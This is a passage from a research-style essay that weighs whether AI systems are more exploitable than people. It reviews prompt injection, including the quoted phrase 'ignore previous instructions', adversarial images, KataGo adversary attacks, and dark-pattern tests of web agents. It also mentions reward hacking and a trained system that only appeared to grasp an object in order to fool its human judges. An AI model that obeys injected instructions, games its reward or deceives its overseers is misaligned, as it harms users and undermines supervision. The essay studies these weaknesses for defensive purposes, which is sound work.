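The critics' point also applies outside games. In January 2026, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compared language models, the programs behind chatbots, with fast-food workers in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads, so that the model wrongly treats the text as an instruction.

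If a drive-through customer orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, the worker will refuse. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this partly to instincts about risk and motive, which make people especially careful when an action could do great harm or can't be undone. People also notice several kinds of context at once: what is said, who is asking, and what is normal for the job. If something feels wrong, they stop and think again, which the essay calls an "interruption reflex".

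They argue that a language model receives all of this as text and has no comparable way to weigh an instruction by who gave it and in what role. It also tends to answer where a worker might say they should ask the boss. They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery or false urgency that wouldn't fool a child.

The essay illustrates this claim but doesn't measure how often people and models actually give in. It also includes an example that counts against the claim. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man who claimed to be a police officer telephoned fast-food restaurants and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. These managers presumably had ordinary instincts and knew their workplaces well. Schneier and Raghavan reply that such scams are often slow, because the scammer has to build up a false situation before asking for anything strange.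 This does differ from hiding a single sentence in an order. But most people who hear the story think they would have hung up, so the managers also made an error that an ordinary person expects to avoid.

### Fair tests for people and machines

Some psychologists and philosophers think we are too quick to infer deep deficiencies from strange machine errors. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they do expect objects to fall but are too clumsy to show it when handling toys.

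Firestone wants researchers to make similar allowances before they conclude that a machine lacks some ability. One way is to give machines human limitations. Tiny changes to a picture, usually invisible to people, can make an image classifier mislabel it. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes to fool classifiers fitted with a model of the human retina. These changes made a cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw the picture only briefly.

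Researchers can also impose the machine's limitations on people. Some classifiers confidently identify meaningless patterns as familiar objects, like a "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and made them choose from the kinds of label available to the machine. The participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. A third approach is to fit the test materials to each subject, just as a psychologist might reward children with stickers and adults with money.

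Allowances like these dispose of the passing trick fairly well, since it disappears if the scoring follows human custom.

The cyclic attack is harder to excuse. KataGo receives an exact description of the board, so misperception can't explain its mistakes. It may play any legal move, including the one that saves its stones. It also had far more time to think than a human would need, yet even a billion visits of search did not rescue it in the five positions that Wang and colleagues tested. And although its original training did little to teach it about rings, versions that were trained on them kept losing to attacks that used new rings.

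Firestone describes a similar case in image recognition. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to tell whether two simple shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. The people and the networks saw the same plain images and chose between the same two answers, so Firestone accepts that these networks probably lacked the ability. The evidence about KataGo and rings seems about as good.

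If the test should be fitted to each subject, as he advises, the parity argument could still hold, because researchers chose the ring positions to target KataGo's weaknesses and have no equivalent set of positions for people.

The distinction between performance and competence may suit language models better, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies it to them. Schneier and Raghavan themselves note that a chatbot will say no if you describe the drive-through and ask whether it should hand over the money. In some sense, then, it has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it when it matters. That may be relevant to Firestone's question of whether machines resemble human minds, but the restaurant loses its money either way, and an attacker cares only about performance.

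### Measuring machines against an ideal human

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, goes further and accuses critics of judging machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Psychologists once showed the same bias towards animals when they compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through a plastic screen, and overlooked how much the setting helped the children.

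One of Buckner's examples is "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. An AI system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game kept turning in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Human players of *Fallout 4* have similarly spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues for small rewards. Critics treat such behaviour as a sign that machines lack common sense, but nobody concludes that the human players have misunderstood the game, and people blame the designers instead.

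Buckner also questions whether machines are always wrong about the images that fool them. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks entirely on such images and found that the networks did well on ordinary pictures. The features that mislead a classifier may therefore be real and useful patterns that people can't see. Buckner adds that this doesn't make the images any less of a security threat.

Neither point does much to defend KataGo. The people who beat its adversary included a novice, so they were not idealised. And no one can claim that KataGo was right about the ring in a way humans fail to appreciate, because its stones were captured.

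Buckner's charge does apply to the critics' view of human experts. The chess players in the *Einstellung* experiments had true evidence and could have found the better solution, but they kept looking at the wrong squares. The restaurant managers were given false information, but they should have refused to strip-search an employee even if a real police officer had asked. Critics should therefore drop the claim that experts err only when the task is hard or the evidence is false. They can still say that an amateur's knowledge would have prevented KataGo's mistake, and that an opponent can cause that mistake almost at will.

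Buckner also worries that people can define "competence" to suit their conclusions. One person could say that KataGo understands liberties because it counts them correctly in nearly every game, while another could deny this because it counts them wrongly around a ring. The two might agree on every fact about the program. The human-robust standard has the advantage of avoiding this dispute, because it depends only on whether a person could have saved the game.

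### Human weakness as a warning

FAR.AI, the research organisation that employed Tseng and Gleave, accepts that people are easy to exploit but draws the opposite conclusion in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many safety researchers had assumed that AI systems would become hard to fool as they became more capable. The essay argues that human-level intelligence is clearly not enough to make a system hard to fool, because people can manipulate other people to an extreme degree. Some cult members have lost their possessions, freedom or lives, even though humans evolved among others who might deceive them and are fairly good at noticing deception.

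One clear example is enough to refute the idea that human-level intelligence guarantees robustness. It doesn't show whether greater intelligence helps, and the essay accepts that it often does. The essay also considers the more hopeful possibility that today's systems are easy to fool because they are less competent than they look, and that the problem will fade once they are truly intelligent. It leaves this open, partly because people may have equivalent weaknesses that are harder to find, since experiments on people are expensive and the brain is difficult to inspect.

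In March 2023 they gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. These were subjective guesses, and the bar for a solution was low. They would count the problem as solved even if attackers could trick an AI system into giving them 10% more resources in a trade, or could temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as nobody could practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe.

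The essay uses the history of codes to illustrate how researchers might solve the problem after AI has transformed society. For decades, codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers, including a 1975 standard that was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has so far withstood intense scrutiny. Defenders of AI systems might eventually gain a similar advantage, though the essay doesn't claim to explain how.

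Human weakness can make AI brittleness a bigger problem, because many plans for safe AI depend on people to catch the machines' mistakes. In one case, training produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object, because that was enough to fool the people judging it. One remedy is to have other AI systems help the judges, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that attackers, or the system under supervision, could exploit those helpers too.

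## Whether people and AI agents fall for the same tricks equally often

The parity argument's second premise is that comparable tricks work on people and machines about equally often. This is a claim about rates, so examples of gullible people can't settle it. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how often people fall for several kinds of manipulation, and since 2025 a few teams have also tested people and AI agents on the same deceptive websites.

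### Pictures altered to fool machines

Researchers can fool an image classifier by calculating how each pixel of a photograph affects the network's answer, then changing many pixels slightly to favour a wrong label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether changes computed from networks also mislead people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They were testing for transfer, which occurs when an attack built against one system also works on another.

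Researchers altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, because pictures that fool several networks are more likely to fool a new one. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". In some trials neither answer was right. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane, altered to push networks towards "dog". People then chose "dog" more often than chance. When the right answer was available, they made more mistakes with altered pictures than with control pictures, which had the same changes flipped upside down.

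*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which the altered pictures raised the error rate by roughly four to nine percentage points. The effect on machines was much larger. Elsayed and colleagues tested their pictures on two networks they had not used to make them, and the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

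People rarely have to identify something in a fifteenth of a second, so Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments without a time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had altered one version so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other as a truck, and they asked which looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people picked the cat version 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time.

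Guessing would give 50%, so the changes moved the network's choices about 18 times as far from chance as people's. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They could still see the omelette clearly, though a classifier no longer recognises it.

Stronger changes to the pictures did cause some mistakes. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Some of the extra errors may have occurred because the changes simply covered up useful details.

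Zhou and Firestone's experiments on meaningless patterns might suggest more overlap than this, since *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people agreed reliably with the machine across a wide range of images. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* points out that a classifier chooses from a thousand labels, while the participants chose from a few. One image contains an orange curve that a classifier labels a volcano with high confidence. The follow-up experiment offered people "volcano" alongside "missile", "table lamp" and "lighter", all of which share that feature. Veerabadran and colleagues summarise the criticism by saying that the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

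In the omelette experiment, people and machines get the same pictures and the same question, but the comparison favors people because the researchers computed the changes to the pictures from neural networks, and nobody can do the same calculation on a brain. The result is therefore good evidence that tricks made for image classifiers barely work on people, but much weaker evidence about how well a trick made for human eyesight could work.

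### An opponent trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to treating people as Wang and colleagues treated KataGo. They trained a network to imitate the choices of 484 earlier participants in a simple game, then froze that network and trained an adversary against it. This is rehearsal, which means practising an attack on a frozen copy or simulation of the victim before using it.

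In the game, a person repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would carry a reward. Its goal was to make the person prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to assign the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

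The researchers recruited 157 people online to play against this adversary. Participants chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect if the squares were equally rewarding. The figure against the simulation was 76.4%, so the attack was only slightly less effective on real people.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays. That adversary succeeded 73.4% of the time. Each adversary had trained against the kind of victim it faced, and people were about as easy to steer as the program. This is probably the best numerical support for parity in any of these experiments, but the program tracks only two numbers, so it is too simple to count as a capable AI system.

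The participants' choices are also hard to call blunders, because they preferred the square they had seen rewarded more often. An expert with the same information might well have done the same, whereas an amateur can see that KataGo is about to lose its ring. The researchers also report success in two other tasks, one about holding back a response and one about exchanging money with a partner. In the money game, they trained one adversary to increase its own earnings and another to make the outcome fair.

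### Experts at work

In 2013, the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published an experiment that tested professionals in their own field rather than online volunteers playing with coloured squares. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

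That is a failure rate of 83%, but the radiologists weren't looking for gorillas. A program trained to find nodules would presumably ignore a gorilla too, and nobody would count that as an error. The experiment does show that experts concentrating on one thing can look directly at something else that is glaring and miss it. The strong chess players who kept looking at the wrong squares made a similar mistake. A deceiver can exploit this tendency, but Drew and his colleagues were not trying to make anyone misread a scan.

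Phishing gives a better idea of how often deceivers succeed. A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get the recipient to reveal a password or otherwise help the attacker. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported on ten simulated phishing campaigns that UC San Diego Health ran on more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a request to update an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one phishing link.

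Even when each email fools few people, a series of them can easily fool most people at least once. If each of ten emails has an independent 7% chance of fooling someone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. The difference between the two emails matters even more for comparing people with machines. The same workforce was 17 times as likely to fall for one as for the other, so people don't fall for phishing at a single rate. Comparing a human rate from one experiment with a machine rate from another could therefore give almost any answer.

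Security experts can fall for phishing too. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, and he has taught online security for years. In March 2025 he wrote on his website that he had fallen for an email imitating Mailchimp, the company that handled his newsletter. He was jet-lagged and overlooked a standard sign of a fake site, which was that his password manager didn't offer to fill in his login details. He typed in his password and a one-time code. He realised his mistake almost at once, but the attacker had already copied about 16,000 subscriber records.

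Hunt had all the knowledge he needed to avoid this. But one case doesn't show how often experts are fooled, and he had presumably recognised a great many similar emails before this one.

### Machines that persuade people

AI can also beat people at persuasion in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

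Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for around eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, and reached 9.7 points. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

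The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity added 6.6 pence to the average gift, and talking to an AI added 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effects on opinions also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

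Not all of this should count as exploitation, because someone who changes their mind after hearing 30 relevant facts may be reasoning well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews other experiments that trace AI persuasion to factual content, and finds conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them more persuasive. In the experiment that *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed the researchers' accuracy threshold, so the chatbot did not persuade people mainly by misinforming them.

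More worryingly, people could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. This looks like an exploitable weakness, but the experiments didn't test persuasion on AI systems, so they don't show whether machines would have done any better.

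### What a fair comparison requires

Peer reviewers of *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) raised a version of the parity argument. Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked delivery upgrade. Web agents are AI systems that operate a browser on someone's behalf. The reviewers noted that the researchers had tested only agents, and suggested that if the designs fool people about as often, the problem is "perhaps less concerning".

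The researchers agreed that a human baseline would help but said they could not take one from earlier studies, which used different designs and websites. They said a good baseline would need participants who match the population in age, education and internet use, and a cover story that doesn't make them unusually suspicious. The phishing figures from San Diego suggest that they were right not to use a baseline from earlier studies.

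People and agents should also face similar stakes, but in experiments they don't. Participants usually shop with made-up money and personal details, so they may be less careful than they are at home, which would make people look easier to fool than they are. Agents have nothing of their own to lose, either in experiments or in real use.

Differences in time and information make the comparison just as hard. People look much more robust to altered pictures when they can take as long as they like. On websites, some agents receive a page's code as well as a picture of it, so they can find a close button that a person can barely see. People can also leave an annoying website, which is often the best way to avoid a trick, but an agent told to finish its task may not consider leaving. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), the researchers therefore told their agents explicitly that they could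 stop.

The hardest condition to meet is that nobody should have tuned the trick to one side. Strictly, exploitability depends on the most damaging opponent for each victim, so testing it would mean giving people and machines different tricks, each as effective as possible. Among these experiments, only Dezfouli and colleagues tried this, in their game. Giving both sides the same trick answers a narrower but practical question, which is whether existing tricks will work more often if an agent takes over a task from a person.

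### The same deceptive websites

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that people and AI agents both fall for dark patterns, which are website designs that trick users. Their 700 tasks are ordinary errands, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, on websites that contain a dark pattern. They copied 100 tasks from real websites and had language models generate the other 600. They then gave tasks from both sets to 200 people with experience using the web, without mentioning the dark patterns.

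People fell for the dark patterns in 31.0% of attempts on the generated websites and 33.4% on the copies of real ones. The rates for six agents ranged from 59.6% to 78.5% on the generated websites and from 55.0% to 71.4% on the copies. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated websites, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, and none ended up with the unwanted result. This is a clear case of brittleness, since the agents were almost perfect when the websites weren't designed to mislead them.

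The generated tasks were slightly biased against agents, because an agent tried each one and the generating system used the outcome to make the deception harder to avoid. The researchers ran only one round of this so that the designs would not fit the agent too closely. The tuning can't explain the whole gap, because the agents did nearly as badly on the real websites, which were designed for human customers.

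Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *SusBench*. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live shopping and service websites and compared five agents with 29 people. Before the researchers explained the study, 25 of the 29 participants believed that the websites themselves were responsible for the dark patterns.

People fell for 32.5% of the designs and the agents for between 31.7% and 37.6%. The researchers could not detect an overall difference. The rates varied far more between types of design than between people and agents:

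| Type of design | People fooled | Agents fooled (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82.4% | 85.3–91.7% |
| Preselected options | 55.9% | 63.3–86.7% |
| Trick wording | 53.3% | 47.7–65.9% |
| Disguised advertisement | 40.0% | 16.1–54.8% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 14.7% | 2.9–17.1% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 13.8% | 0–34.5% |
| Fake social proof (such as invented reviews) | 9.1% | 6.1–7.4% |
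| Forced action (such as creating an account) | 8.3% | 8.3–17.1% |
| Misleading prominence | 0% | 0–4.8% |

With only 29 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and no difference for any single type of design was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The participants were also young and well educated, with a median age of 25. Other research has found that less educated people are more susceptible to such designs and that older people respond more to false urgency, so a representative sample might have done worse.

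A smaller comparison falls between these two. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people and six agents faced the same 16 designs. People working alone fell for 28% of them on average. Three agents that ran on general-purpose language models each fell for six, or 37.5%. Each agent was run only once, so a gap of that size is little evidence of a real difference. People and agents struggled with mostly the same designs, especially bad default settings, trick questions and hidden information.

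People and agents failed for different reasons, though. People skimmed pages and followed habits, such as assuming that a website always requires an account. Agents put finishing the task first. One noticed that a box agreeing to share information was already ticked and concluded that it didn't need to touch the box. Another saw a duplicate item in the shopping cart and went on to the checkout, whereas 70% of the people who found an extra item in the cart removed it.

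### Why the two larger studies disagree

The human results in *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* almost coincide, with people falling for about a third of the designs in each. The studies disagree about the agents, even though both tested agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The gap also varies a great deal with the type of design. These are the rates for people and for GPT-5 on three roughly matching types, with *DECEPTICON*'s figures taken from the generated websites:

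| Type of design | People, Cuvin and colleagues | GPT-5, Cuvin and colleagues | People, Guo and colleagues | GPT-5, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extras slipped in or preselected | 54.5% | 62.5% | 55.9% | 63.3% |
| Forced action | 33.8% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Fake social proof | 17.7% | 88.6% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The two studies agree almost perfectly on preselected extras but disagree sharply on fake popularity. They used different browsing software to connect GPT-5 to the websites, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the wording of the tasks seems a more likely explanation. Guo and colleagues made their instructions specific enough that an agent would not need to ask for clarification. At least some of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks were vaguer. One asked for "the best Air Fryer" on a website where a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular one.

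Gemini 2.5 Flash, with little time to reason, dismissed that pop-up as "classic marketing". With much more time, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the message might be a sign that the product was worthwhile, and bought it. If a user doesn't say what "best" means, an agent may treat the seller's claims as evidence. People given the same vague instructions were much less likely to do so. This fits Schneier and Raghavan's view that language models are bad at taking account of who is speaking and why, but neither team ran the other's tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

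Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable agents are easier to mislead. In one family of models, the share of successful deceptions rose from 38.5% for the smallest model to 73.7% for the largest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 37.6% to 71.2% as the researchers let the model reason more, but for OpenAI's o3 it stayed flat.

These figures may partly reflect how far the agents got, since an agent that gets lost before reaching the deception can't fall for it. The smallest model completed 11.7% of its tasks and fell for the deception in 38.5%, so it did neither in at least 49.8% of attempts. An agent can also do both, and the largest model's two rates add up to more than 100%, so it may have had no attempts in which it did neither. For Gemini, the minimum share of attempts with neither outcome was 46% at the low setting and 2% at the high one. The air fryer example suggests that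 extra reasoning sometimes does harm, but the averages don't establish that capability itself makes agents more gullible.

All of these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones could do better or worse. When Cuvin and colleagues described dark patterns to four agents in advance and told the agents to avoid them, deceptions fell by an average of 12%. Having a second model point out the suspicious part of each page reduced deceptions by 28.6%. Unprotected agents did worst on designs that put obstacles in the user's way, falling for between 86% and 100% of them. People, who also had no warning, fell for 44% of these designs.

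### Where agents do better

Some agents fall for particular tricks less often than people do. In *SusBench*, agents that could read a page's code fell for at most 6.9% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 13.8% for people. Agents that saw only a picture of the page fell for 34.5%. Reading the code may have helped because it revealed close buttons that the designers had made hard to see.

The same software could make agents worse at spotting disguised advertisements. It marked a fake button as clickable but left the word "Advertisement" outside the marked area. Two of the three agents that used the software fell for more than half of these designs. The agents that saw only the picture fell for 16.1%, compared with 40.0% for humans. An agent's weaknesses can therefore depend on how developers connect it to the web as well as on the model itself.

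Agents can also do better by asking the user. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, OpenAI's Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so it did not fall for any outright. In *SusBench*, a similar OpenAI agent got less credit for such caution because an automatic reply answered "yes" whenever it asked for permission.

But the benefit depends on what the user answers. When people watched recordings of Operator at work and could approve or reject what it did, they avoided about 85% of the deceptions on average, compared with 72% when they worked alone. On a website that only seemed to require registration, they avoided the trap 25% of the time with the agent and 40% without it. Only about a dozen people saw each design under each condition, so the percentages for individual designs are rough. The researchers thought people tended to follow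 the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

### Tricks made for people and tricks made for machines

The second premise of the parity argument is reasonably well supported for one kind of trick. When the task was specific and the deception was designed for people, agents from 2025 fell for it about as often as people did, and mostly in the same places. This is evidence against the sweeping claim that AI agents are far more gullible than people. But in *DECEPTICON*, which used vaguer tasks and different designs, agents fell for the deceptions around twice as often as people did. Parity is therefore closer to the best case for these agents than to a general rule.

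AI systems fall for tricks made for machines more often than people do. Changes to a photograph that redirected a network's choice in most trials barely affected people's choices, and the cyclic attack similarly affected KataGo far more than people. Cuvin and colleagues also cite research in which pop-ups that people typically ignore often fooled agents. So an agent that replaces a person at a website has most of that person's weaknesses, plus others.

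Agents escape some human weaknesses, such as jet lag. The gap between people and agents may also be smaller than it looks, because Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary worked well on people even though it had trained against only a rough imitation of them. It might have done considerably better if it had trained against a faithful copy of one particular person.

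## What an exploit costs to find, and whether the victim learns

The parity argument's third premise is that an exploit against an AI system takes at least as much effort to find as one against a person, and doesn't keep working for longer. That depends partly on how much an attacker gains from having a copy of the target to practise on. Wang and colleagues had an exact copy of KataGo, while Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on a rough imitation of people because nobody can copy a person.

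### Practising in private

In the 2023 forum debate about the Go result, one participant imagined a program that plays a particular Go professional on a particular day, then travels back in time to play the same person again, millions of times over. A good amateur studies the games. The participant thought this might reveal a wrong idea that the professional had never noticed, and a type of position that reliably produced the same oversight, though he wasn't sure. Kosoy was more sceptical, but she granted that you might eventually find something if you could reset a champion's memory after every game. The perfect simulator of Magnus Carlsen serves the same purpose.

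In each case the victim forgets every attempt, nobody else hears about it, and a failed trick costs the attacker nothing. Some simple arithmetic shows how valuable this is. Suppose each trick an attacker thinks of has a probability p of working, independently of the others. The chance that k tricks all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one trick in a hundred works and the attacker can test 300 of them in private, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The attacker then uses only the trick that worked, so spectators see it succeed on the first attempt.

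| Tricks tested | Chance of finding one if 1 in 100 works | Chance of finding one if 1 in 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of success.

A machine could be much easier to exploit than a person even if both fell for exactly the same share of tricks, as the parity argument's second premise requires. If a Go champion and a Go program each fell for one trick in a hundred, the champion's opponent would have to try tricks in real games, and would have less than a 10% chance of finding one that works in ten games, even if the champion learned nothing from the failures. The program's opponent could test tricks beforehand and be 95% sure of having one that works before the first game.

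The formula is only a rough guide. Real tricks aren't independent, and 300 small variations on one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. But the program that attacked KataGo didn't test tricks blindly. It learned from its games, so it could improve on an idea that nearly worked. We also can't use the formula to find out whether any winning trick exists. If p is zero, no amount of practice will help, and people disagree about whether p is zero for Go champions.

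### Practising on other people

Fraudsters can't reset a victim and try again, but they can test a trick on many similar people. At UC San Diego Health, the email about the holiday policy fooled far more people than the one about an Outlook password. A real attacker could have tried both on a small group, then sent everyone else only the one that worked better. This kind of rehearsal works because a trick that fools one employee often fools others.

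The same formula applies if k is the number of people instead of the number of tricks. A letter that fools one reader in a hundred has a 95% chance of fooling at least one of 300 readers. A fraudster can make money this way because any victim will do, but the method would be little use to somebody who has to beat a particular Go champion.

A champion's opponents can study published games, but those games show only how the champion played in positions that came up. Wang and colleagues could test KataGo in any position they liked. The parity argument is therefore more plausible for mass fraud, where attackers can practise on the public, than for attacks on a chosen expert.

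### Measuring robustness by what an attack costs

If nearly everything is exploitable, it is more informative to ask how hard an exploit is to find. Tseng and colleagues propose a measure called training-compute robustness. For a Go program that uses a fixed amount of computing power per move, robustness at level q is the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it in at least a fraction 1 − q of games, while using no more computing power per move than the program does.

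Their unit is the GPU-day, one day's work by an Nvidia V100 graphics chip. KataGo's May 2024 network took about 41,500 GPU-days to train. An adversary trained for 3,671 GPU-days beat it in 75% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. So KataGo's robustness at level 0.25, with that much search, is at most 3,671 GPU-days, or about 9% of the compute used to train the network.

It is "at most" because somebody might find a method that takes less compute. Nobody can check every way of training an opponent, so experiments can show that a program takes little compute to beat but can't prove that it takes a lot. At level 0.5, an attacker needs at most the compute used to train the program, since a copy of it would win half its games. If the attacker can simply copy the program, no training is needed. An attack is therefore interesting only if it wins well over half its games or takes much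 less compute than training the victim did.

We have no comparable figure for finding a person's weaknesses. We could count the months that Kramnik's team spent preparing for Kasparov, but Kramnik also drew on a lifetime of chess, and it is hard to say how much of that to count.

### Training KataGo on the trap

KataGo's developers tried the most direct defence, training the program on the kinds of positions it misjudged. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. They added more positions as Go players online found other rings that KataGo misjudged. At first, this seemed to fix the problem. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the new network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

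But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved network, the adversary won 47% of games with KataGo using 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had trained on rings for a year. A new version of the cyclic attack beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits.

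In February 2024, the developers added positions from both of these attacks. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero over 200 games. This fix took effect faster than the fix for the original attack. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

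Training that adversary took 9% as much compute in total as training KataGo, but most of this had gone into the earlier adversaries it was based on. The extra training took only 293 GPU-days, so someone who already had the older attack could adapt it to the repaired program with about 0.7% of the compute used to train the program. The researchers stopped while the win rate was still rising, because games against a KataGo that searches deeply are slow and take a lot of compute.

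KataGo has learned about many rings but keeps losing to new ones. Its developer explained why in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by FAR.AI. Situations involving rings vary enormously. The ring can be large or small, the stones inside it can be alive or doomed, and it may or may not be racing to capture another group. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but KataGo encounters them far more often than rings, and what it learns about one ring doesn't carry over well to the next. An adversary settles on the first weakness it finds and gains nothing by looking for others, so repairing that weakness leaves many untouched.

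He thought the gift attack was different because it exploits a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which search corrects more easily. The rule against repeating earlier positions almost never affects the best move. KataGo's network seems not to account for the rule in these positions, since its predictions stayed the same when he changed it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether repeating this process would exhaust the supply of attacks. They began with the KataGo network that had lost to the original cyclic attack. In each round they trained the network to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network. The network played 18% of its practice games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

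After nine rounds, the program could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The ninth adversary, which it had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This adversary had used 26% as much computing power as the program, whose total includes the attacks used in its defence.

The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never seen the intermediate versions of the program. These better imitate an outside attacker, who would see only the finished version. At 512 visits, one adversary won 81% of games using 5% as much computing power as the program, and the other won 91% using 9%. Against deeper search, at 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. The original adversary had won 97% at that setting, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat.

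The program can still be beaten when it searches deeply, as the ninth adversary shows. A stalled training run may also suddenly succeed, as the original adversary's did after several hundred GPU-days of little progress, so the compute used in a failed attack is a poor guide to how much a successful one would need.

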